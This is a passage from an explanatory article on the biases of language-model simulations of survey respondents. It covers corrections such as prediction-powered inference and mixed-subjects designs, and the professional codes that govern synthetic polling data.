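A more specific political mechanism may also contribute. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), models had nearly 150,000 debate conversations with simulated users who held different political values. The researchers separated users' values from the positions they defended. For instance, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it expands the state. The models accepted left-wing users'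 arguments more often than right-wing users' arguments, even when both defended the same position.

This resembles the simulation in the carbon tax example that reacts too strongly. If left-wing reasoning sways a model more than right-wing reasoning does, a simulated Democrat will win over more opponents than a simulated Republican. The four models were open models from the Qwen and Llama families, and they answered without a persona, so the effect may differ in a simulated debate. Further training on political material with articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia could largely erase the preference or reverse it.

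### Conforming to other people's answers

Few debate simulations can be compared with real participants. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) allows this comparison because it replicates an experiment that people had already completed. Participants rated a statement about immigration or energy from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They then saw other people's ratings, could change their own, and chose whom to follow. Twelve open models simulated 341 participants going through the same steps, using each person's demographic details and personality scores.

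The initial ratings of 10 of the 12 models differed significantly from the human ones. Models trained to reason before answering disagreed with the statements too often, and the others generally agreed too much. Even the best model's ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of the people it was simulating.

To measure conformity, the researchers compared two differences:

influence = correlation of (others' average − first rating) with (second rating − first rating)

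If someone answers 1, sees a group average of 3 and changes to 2, their initial distance from the average is 2 and their shift is 1. A high correlation between the two means that people further from the group move further towards it. The correlation was about 0.32 for the human participants and higher for 11 of the 12 models. Among the models without extended reasoning, most of these higher correlations were between 0.44 and 0.55. The remaining model, a small Qwen model, had a correlation of −0.02.

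The measure probably exaggerates conformity for erratic respondents, since the first rating appears in both differences. Someone who answers unusually low by chance will tend to give a higher answer next time, even without seeing the others' ratings. Proma and colleagues ran the models at a high temperature (1.2), which adds such noise. Still, the models changed their ratings more than people did on average, so simulated people would probably reach agreement too easily.

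This conformity differs from drift towards a default stance. A model that follows the majority would move right in a conservative group and left in a progressive one. The two can look the same in a debate between a Republican, a Democrat and a nominally neutral participant who leans left, so the debates without the neutral participant are especially useful for telling them apart.

### The case for social simulation

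Anthis and colleagues accept many of these faults but argue that researchers can fix them. They list five challenges: too little diversity, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, sycophancy, humanlike results produced by nonhuman mechanisms, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. For now, they recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. Anthis told Stanford HAI that another year of work could bring substantial improvements.

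The evidence for their proposed remedies is uneven. They suggest giving models much more information about each person, but in the mega-study this improved correlations only modestly and accuracy hardly at all. They also suggest asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a persona, which fits Vivalt's results well. Training models on past experiments is also promising. When researchers trained a Qwen model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, its predicted answers in new studies were 26 per cent closer to the human distributions than the original model's. However, Centaur, a model trained to predict human behaviour, made worse digital twins than GPT-4.1 did.

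*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) accepts that GPT-4 predicted treatment effects well, but argues that this doesn't justify replacing human participants. A simulated group might polarise because the model's training text describes such groups polarising, because the prompt told the members to be partisan, or because of what the members said to one another. A researcher would learn about discussion only in the third case, but the final opinions could be identical in all three.

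Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' experiment shows that a control without discussion can help to separate these explanations. Repeating the simulation with another model can also help. A researcher who ran their experiment only with Claude Opus 5 might have concluded that discussion brings opponents together, while one who used only GPT-4.1 might have concluded that it keeps them apart.

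## What biased simulations do to research findings, and how they can be corrected

Simulated people cost so little that a researcher can produce 10,000 of them where a pollster would interview 400, which makes the margin of error much smaller. That margin reflects only how much the result would vary if the researcher drew new respondents from the same model, not any error in how the model represents the public.

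### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Verasight's test with 500 and 5,000 simulated people showed that a larger sample leaves a simulation's bias in place. The larger sample also makes the wrong result look more certain. Suppose 50 per cent of the public support a policy, but a model's simulated respondents say yes 62 per cent of the time. For n simulated respondents, the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, is:

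mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

The bias is 12 percentage points, or 144 when squared. The variance of a single yes-or-no answer is 62 × 38 = 2,356 squared percentage points. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) and the 95 per cent confidence interval for a sample result of exactly 62 per cent.

| Simulated respondents | 95% confidence interval | Typical error in points |
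|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.5 to 75.5 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 52.5 to 71.5 | 12.9 |
| 1,000 | 59.0 to 65.0 | 12.1 |
| 10,000 | 61.0 to 63.0 | 12.0 |

The interval from 50 simulated respondents is wide enough to include the true value, but the interval from 10,000 extends only about one point either side of 62 and misses the true value by 11 points. A random sample of 17 real people would have about the same typical error as the 10,000 simulated respondents.

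Variance compression makes the interval even more misleading on rating scales. If real answers have a standard deviation of 25 and simulated ones 15, the simulation's margin of error will be 40 per cent smaller than that of a human sample of the same size.

### Errors in regressions

An error that is the same for everyone cancels out of regression estimates such as the gap between two parties, as it does with treatment effects. If the error differs between groups, it biases the estimate, even if it averages to zero overall.

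Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the formula for the simplest regression, with one explanatory variable Z. If ε is the simulated answer minus the human one, then:

error in the coefficient = Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

Suppose half the population are Republicans (Z = 1) and half are Democrats (Z = 0), and their real average support for a carbon tax is 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A simulation gives 35 and 65. The overall average is 50 in both cases, but the simulated parties are 30 points apart instead of 20. The covariance between the simulation's error and Z is −2.5 and the variance of Z is 0.25, so the coefficient on Z is off by −10.

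Even labels that are mostly accurate can bias research findings. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a model labelled 90 per cent of items correctly. When the researchers used these labels in a regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

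With a large enough simulated sample, almost any such error becomes statistically significant. Cui and colleagues (2025) simulated 156 published experiments from psychology and management. According to Hullman and colleagues, the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant with human participants. Some of those effects may be real and were missed by small human studies, but probably not most of them.

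### Choosing among prompts and models

The calculations so far assume one simulation with one fixed bias. In practice, a researcher must choose a model, a temperature, a persona format and a question format, and each combination has its own bias. Psychologists call this freedom analytic flexibility, and they have learned from their own field that researchers who can try many analyses and report only one can find support for almost any claim.

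Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter. The first study used data from 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one comparing their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between their two scores was 0.26. Cummins then simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, combining nine models with different temperatures or levels of reasoning, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of splitting the questions between prompts.

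The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. A researcher could therefore have reported a statistically significant finding that believers in a just world favour white people, or one that they favour Black people. No single setting explained the variation. For example, with GPT-3.5, full demographic details and one question per prompt, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

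The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people (its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45). When Cummins split the real people into random halves, one half predicted the other's correlation about as badly as the typical simulation did. So the study can't show precisely how wrong each configuration was. But all 252 configurations simulated the same people, and their correlations still differed far more than chance would explain. Even at a temperature of zero, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.37, whereas chance alone would give about 0.11 in a sample of this size.

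The second study repeated a test from Argyle and colleagues' original paper on silicon samples. The test measured how strongly pairs of survey answers, such as church attendance and party, were associated, and compared the pattern in human and simulated data. Argyle and colleagues' simulated pattern correlated with the human one at 0.72. Cummins tried 66 configurations, and in the 53 that gave usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

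A configuration's success in one study doesn't carry over well to another, which limits the value of finding the best configuration and keeping it. GPT-3.5 with full details and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study but was well below average in the first. Newer models had no clear advantage. Cummins tried choosing the best configuration on half of the human data and testing it on the other half. With 500 respondents this worked, and the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. With 85 respondents it failed. The chosen configuration's correlation was within 0.003 of the human one in the first half, but in the second half it was −0.02, compared with 0.36 in the human data.

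Cummins recommends that researchers write down in advance what they will use the simulation for and how they will judge it, report results for every plausible configuration, and test the chosen one on human data they didn't use to choose it. These steps are sensible, but they mean that a trustworthy simulation requires data from a fair number of real respondents, and those data could be put to better use than choosing a prompt.

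### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses real respondents to correct the estimate itself. The researcher interviews a small sample and simulates the same people. The researcher also simulates a much larger sample from the same population. In the notation used here, the version that Hullman and colleagues present for an average is:

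estimate = H + w × (L − S)

H is the average of the human answers, S is the simulated average for the people interviewed, L is the simulated average for the large sample, and w is a weight the researcher chooses.

In an example with 400 real people, 51 per cent support the policy. Support is 61 per cent among their simulated counterparts and 62 per cent among 10,000 other simulated people. The model greatly overstates support in both simulated samples, so the error cancels out in L − S, leaving a difference of 1 point. This difference suggests that the 400 people happened to be slightly less supportive than the population they came from, so the method raises the human figure slightly to compensate. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 51 + 1 = 52 per cent.

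Both simulated averages come from the same population and the same model, so the difference between them averages zero over repeated surveys. The estimate is therefore right on average, regardless of the weight or the size of the model's bias. The weight only affects how much the estimate varies from survey to survey.

If human and simulated answers vary equally, with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and that person's simulated answer, then for n people and N further simulated ones:

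variance = (σ² / n) × (1 − 2wρ + w² × (1 + n/N))

The term with a minus sign is the benefit. When the 400 people are unusually supportive by chance, their simulated counterparts tend to be too, and subtracting S removes some of that accident. The term with w² is the cost, because the simulated averages have random errors of their own. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

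w = ρ / (1 + n/N)

With a correlation of 0.3, the weight is 0.3 / 1.04, or about 0.29. Rounding it to 0.3 gives an estimate of 51.3 per cent. If the simulated answers vary less than the human ones, the researcher multiplies the weight by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The table compares the options.

| Weight | Estimate | Typical error in points | Equivalent number of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
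| 0 (human sample only) | 51.0% | 2.50 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 2.39 | 438 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 3.00 | 278 |

With a well-chosen weight, the 10,000 simulated respondents are worth about 40 extra people, but with a weight of 1 they make the estimate worse than if the researcher had ignored them. The most intuitive correction amounts to using a weight of 1. Someone who sees that the simulation overstated support by 10 points among the 400, and therefore subtracts 10 from 62, also gets 52. With these sample sizes, that correction improves on the human sample only if the correlation is above 0.52.

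Even a million simulated people would not help much. With the best weighting of simulated and human data, the variance of the estimate cannot fall below 1 − ρ² times that of the human sample alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human responses. For a sample of 400 people, a correlation of 0.3 would therefore add the equivalent of at most 40 people. Doubling the effective sample size would take a correlation of about 0.7. The digital twins in the 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues had a correlation of 0.20 with their human counterparts, which would add the equivalent of about 16 people.

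The variance formula doesn't include the 12-point bias, so for this purpose a model with a strong political lean is as useful as a neutral one if it distinguishes supporters from opponents equally well. A model that gives everyone the same answer doesn't help, even if that answer matches the national average.

A method that is right on average can still make the estimate from a single survey less accurate. If true support is 50 per cent, as in the first example, both weights in the table happen to move the estimate further from the truth.

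The 400 people must also be a random sample of the target population, or the researcher must be able to weight them to represent it, and the model must not have learned from their answers. If they are volunteers from an online panel who are more liberal than other people of the same age and education, H will be too high, and the researcher can't detect this from L − S. Hullman and colleagues describe a variant by Guerdan and colleagues (2025) for samples that differ from the target population. It remains valid if the researcher correctly models either how people entered the sample or how they answer.

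Small groups gain the least in absolute terms. If a national poll includes 50 members of a minority, researchers have only those 50 people's answers with which to correct the simulated ones. If the simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.3, the corrected result is about as precise as interviewing 55 people, even though a model can generate hundreds of simulated respondents in minutes.

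### Mixed samples in practice

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) extends this method to study planning. It treats human answers as the gold standard and model predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. A researcher can use the cost of each and the correlation between them to work out which mix gives the most precise result for a given budget.

The gains so far have been modest. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. In the simple formula above, this gain corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) used 100 human responses from each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14 per cent.

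The method saves money only if simulated answers cost much less than interviews. If an interview costs $5, the 40 extra people in the example are worth $200, but the researcher has to simulate 10,400 people to get them, so each simulated answer must cost less than 2 cents. A short question to a small model could easily cost less than that.

Experiments need a version of the method that corrects a difference between groups. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive several in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. They consider it unreliable to replace participants with simulated ones, so they use the predictions as extra measurements within a randomised experiment. Under stated conditions on the design, their estimates of the average treatment effect are unbiased even in small samples. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) explains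 how to apply the method with their software.

Most research that supports simulation uses a different approach, which Hullman and colleagues call "validate-then-simulate". The researcher shows that simulated and human answers match on some questions, then relies on the simulation for others. Hullman and colleagues draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues (2025) to set out two conditions that would make this safe. First, the model must not have seen the test questions or results in training. Second, its errors must not change the averages that define the quantity of interest, as they did in the carbon tax example. The first condition is hard to check because the developers of the best models rarely publish their training data. Checking the second requires the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

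The mixed design avoids both conditions because researchers collect some human answers to every question they report on. But Hullman and colleagues object to this design too, arguing that once researchers have enough people to estimate the model's errors reliably, they may already have enough to answer the original question. They think mixing is most justified in expensive, high-stakes research, such as studies of health interventions, where a gain of 13 per cent could save a lot of money. For an ordinary opinion poll, it hardly seems worth the effort until the correlations improve.

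### Training models on survey data

A better model would raise those correlations, and several teams have tried to remove the errors from the model itself. The most direct way is to train it on real survey results. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduces SubPOP, a collection of public opinion data 6.5 times larger than earlier ones. Each training example pairs a group and a question with the distribution of the group's actual answers, a combination rare in ordinary web text. The paper reports that after this training, the Wasserstein distance between the models' distributions and the human ones was 32 to 46 per cent smaller than with the best alternative methods.

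That is a large improvement, but 54 to 68 per cent of the distance remains. In the earlier gun-control example, the hypothetical model's distance from the Democrats would fall from 0.22 to between 0.12 and 0.15. The training also targets each group's answers to one question at a time, so it doesn't directly teach the model how answers to different questions are related. Williams and colleagues (2026) found that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

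Researchers can combine fine-tuning with prediction-powered inference as long as they keep the interviewed people's answers out of the training data. Otherwise the model would seem to predict those people better than it predicts anyone else.

### Predicting new answers from old ones

A model might predict a person's answer to a survey question better if it is also given their answers to other questions. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using data from the 2024 Taiwan Election and Democratization Study. For each respondent, they gave three open models five demographic facts and 28 answers, and had them predict 14 others. The term "cross-survey" is slightly misleading, since both sets of questions come from the same survey.

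| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Statistical model, demographic facts only | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5 27B) | 52.1% |
| Statistical model, demographic facts and 28 answers | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues emphasise that the language model reached roughly 90 per cent of the accuracy of the better statistical model without training on any Taiwanese respondents. Always choosing the most common answer gives 46.6 per cent accuracy, and the language model achieved a little less than half of the possible gain over that. The prompt also helped the model by stating how the population had answered each question, which a researcher with a new question wouldn't know.

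The models did best on the question of which party would most improve welfare, averaging 67 per cent accuracy, slightly above the statistical model. They did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the main division in its politics, with 23 per cent accuracy compared with the statistical model's 56 per cent. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on this subject. The question also had an 11-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, but the statistical model used the same scale.

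### More realistic disagreement

Simulated people also follow their own party's positions more closely than real people do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that, in three American surveys, simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as human ones. The usual remedies, such as raising the temperature or telling the model to be diverse, reduced these correlations mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly. One model's personas, when asked twice, were only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent as real people asked twice, ten days apart.

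Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting traits. They randomly assigned a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and issues on which the persona disagrees with its party. Personas with less interest in politics disagreed with their party more often, as political scientists have long observed in real voters. The researchers then made each persona's answers more consistent and adjusted the results to match real percentages for the whole population and for each party.

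The researchers measured error by comparing the table of correlations among simulated answers with the human one. On the first survey, which had 14 questions, the Qwen model's error with the new method was 1.68. Two groups of real people differed by 1.10, so no simulation could be expected to do much better. Other kinds of persona had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 when they were made to answer as consistently as people do. Across the 91 pairs of questions, a typical correlation was off by about 0.18 with the new method and 0.23 to 0.27 with the others, compared with 0.12 between human samples.

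Bang and colleagues chose all the settings using half of the first survey, then reused them on the other half, two more surveys and a second model family, changing only the issue names. At equal consistency, their method had the lowest error in all six combinations of open model and survey. This is the most convincing held-out test among these remedies, although errors stayed above the human level and GPT-6.1 Sol improved only partially.

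The method needs real percentages for each question and party, so it can't replace a poll on a new issue. It also assigns individual quirks at random. A simulated Ohio Republican may now disagree with the party on climate change, but the real person with the same profile may disagree on taxes. The simulated population becomes more realistic, which is useful for studying how opinions fit together, but there is no reason to expect more accurate predictions for individuals, which prediction-powered inference relies on.

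### Rewording the prompt

One correction that takes little effort is to reword the prompt. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tried to stop models from choosing the most socially acceptable answer. They used three models to simulate how 5,441 Americans would answer ten questions on subjects such as refugees, gun control and gay marriage. Asking what "this respondent" would think, in more neutral language, brought the answers closer to the human ones for two of the three models. Encouraging the models to be analytical or sincere had no systematic benefit.

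However, ten questions are a small sample of what a pollster might ask, no matter how many people the researchers simulate for each. When Chapala and colleagues took this into account, most of the improvements varied too much between questions to expect them on new ones. Only the change to the third person on its own helped reliably, improving one small Llama model on both measures and GPT-4.1-mini on one. On a later American survey and in three other Western populations, the rewording helped with some questions and not others.

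On every question where the researchers could identify a socially desirable answer, it was also the more left-wing one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rewording reduced social desirability bias, a political lean or both.

Some plausible instructions make simulations less accurate. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) simulated voters in three American presidential elections with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model. The models predicted about 85 per cent of individual votes correctly, but their estimates of some groups' vote shares were off by 10 percentage points or more. Telling the models to be fair did not reduce these errors and could double them. Fairness usually means treating groups alike, whereas an accurate simulation has to reproduce the differences in how they vote.

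Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer didn't help either, because that has much the same effect as always taking the most probable answer.

Leaving out information worked better, but only for some traits. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the profiles, the largest error for men or women fell by 42 per cent with Claude and 22 per cent with Llama. But removing race increased the average group error by more than 40 per cent. The researchers could not have been sure of this before they compared the results with real votes.

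### What professional bodies allow

Companies already sell simulated data to clients, and some of it is published as polling. FiftyPlusOne, which collects and averages American polls, decided to exclude simulated data after coming across several cases, including one that appeared in March 2026. The same month, Qualtrics, a survey company, announced that its clients could combine simulated and human panels.

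The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its code of ethics in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), research participants are human beings, and members should not describe data created by AI as a "poll" or "survey". Anyone who includes simulated respondents has to identify them and explain how their answers were generated. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) also lists explicit reporting of the number of human responses behind each estimate. The invented study above would therefore have to report 400 human respondents, not 438 or 10,400.

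The code also forbids members from knowingly implying more confidence than their methods warrant. Reporting a one-point margin of error for 10,000 simulated people would be hard to defend under that rule.

Market researchers have a similar code from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and ESOMAR, an international research association. Its introduction lists synthetic data among the technologies changing the field. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, researchers who publish results must tell the public if they used AI or synthetic data. The code binds all ESOMAR members, and more than 60 associations endorse it, according to Daily Research News Online.

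These codes require disclosure but do not ban simulation. Some organisations go further. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion, although its researchers may use AI to write code or sort open-ended answers. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, takes a similar view in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. Both organisations have a stake in human surveys, but the evidence on bias supports their caution.

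In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) sees a role for simulated respondents in testing a questionnaire before people receive it. A simulated respondent's political lean hardly matters when the goal is to find errors such as a question that sends everyone to the wrong page. The task force considers it riskier to fill gaps in human data with simulated answers, and riskiest to replace human respondents entirely.

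Simulation can also help a researcher decide which experiments to run, since a later human study will reveal the mistakes. How much it helps depends on how many false positives it produces. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed messages work. If a model flagged 81 per cent of the effective messages and 83 per cent of the others, the highest rates that Cui and colleagues found, the researcher would still have about 83 messages to test, and only about 8 of them would work. Ranking the messages by predicted effect may be more useful than classifying each as effective or ineffective, although models are most likely to get the direction wrong when the effects are small.

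Rossi and colleagues raise a more basic objection to treating simulated answers as data about people. All models simplify, and they can still be useful if researchers know how and why they are wrong, but researchers usually know neither about a commercial language model.

Simulated respondents are most appealing as substitutes for people who are expensive or difficult to interview. But Rothschild and colleagues think that the harder a population is to reach, the less accurate its simulated answers are likely to be. Models may be better at simulating ordinary online respondents, who are already fairly cheap to survey.
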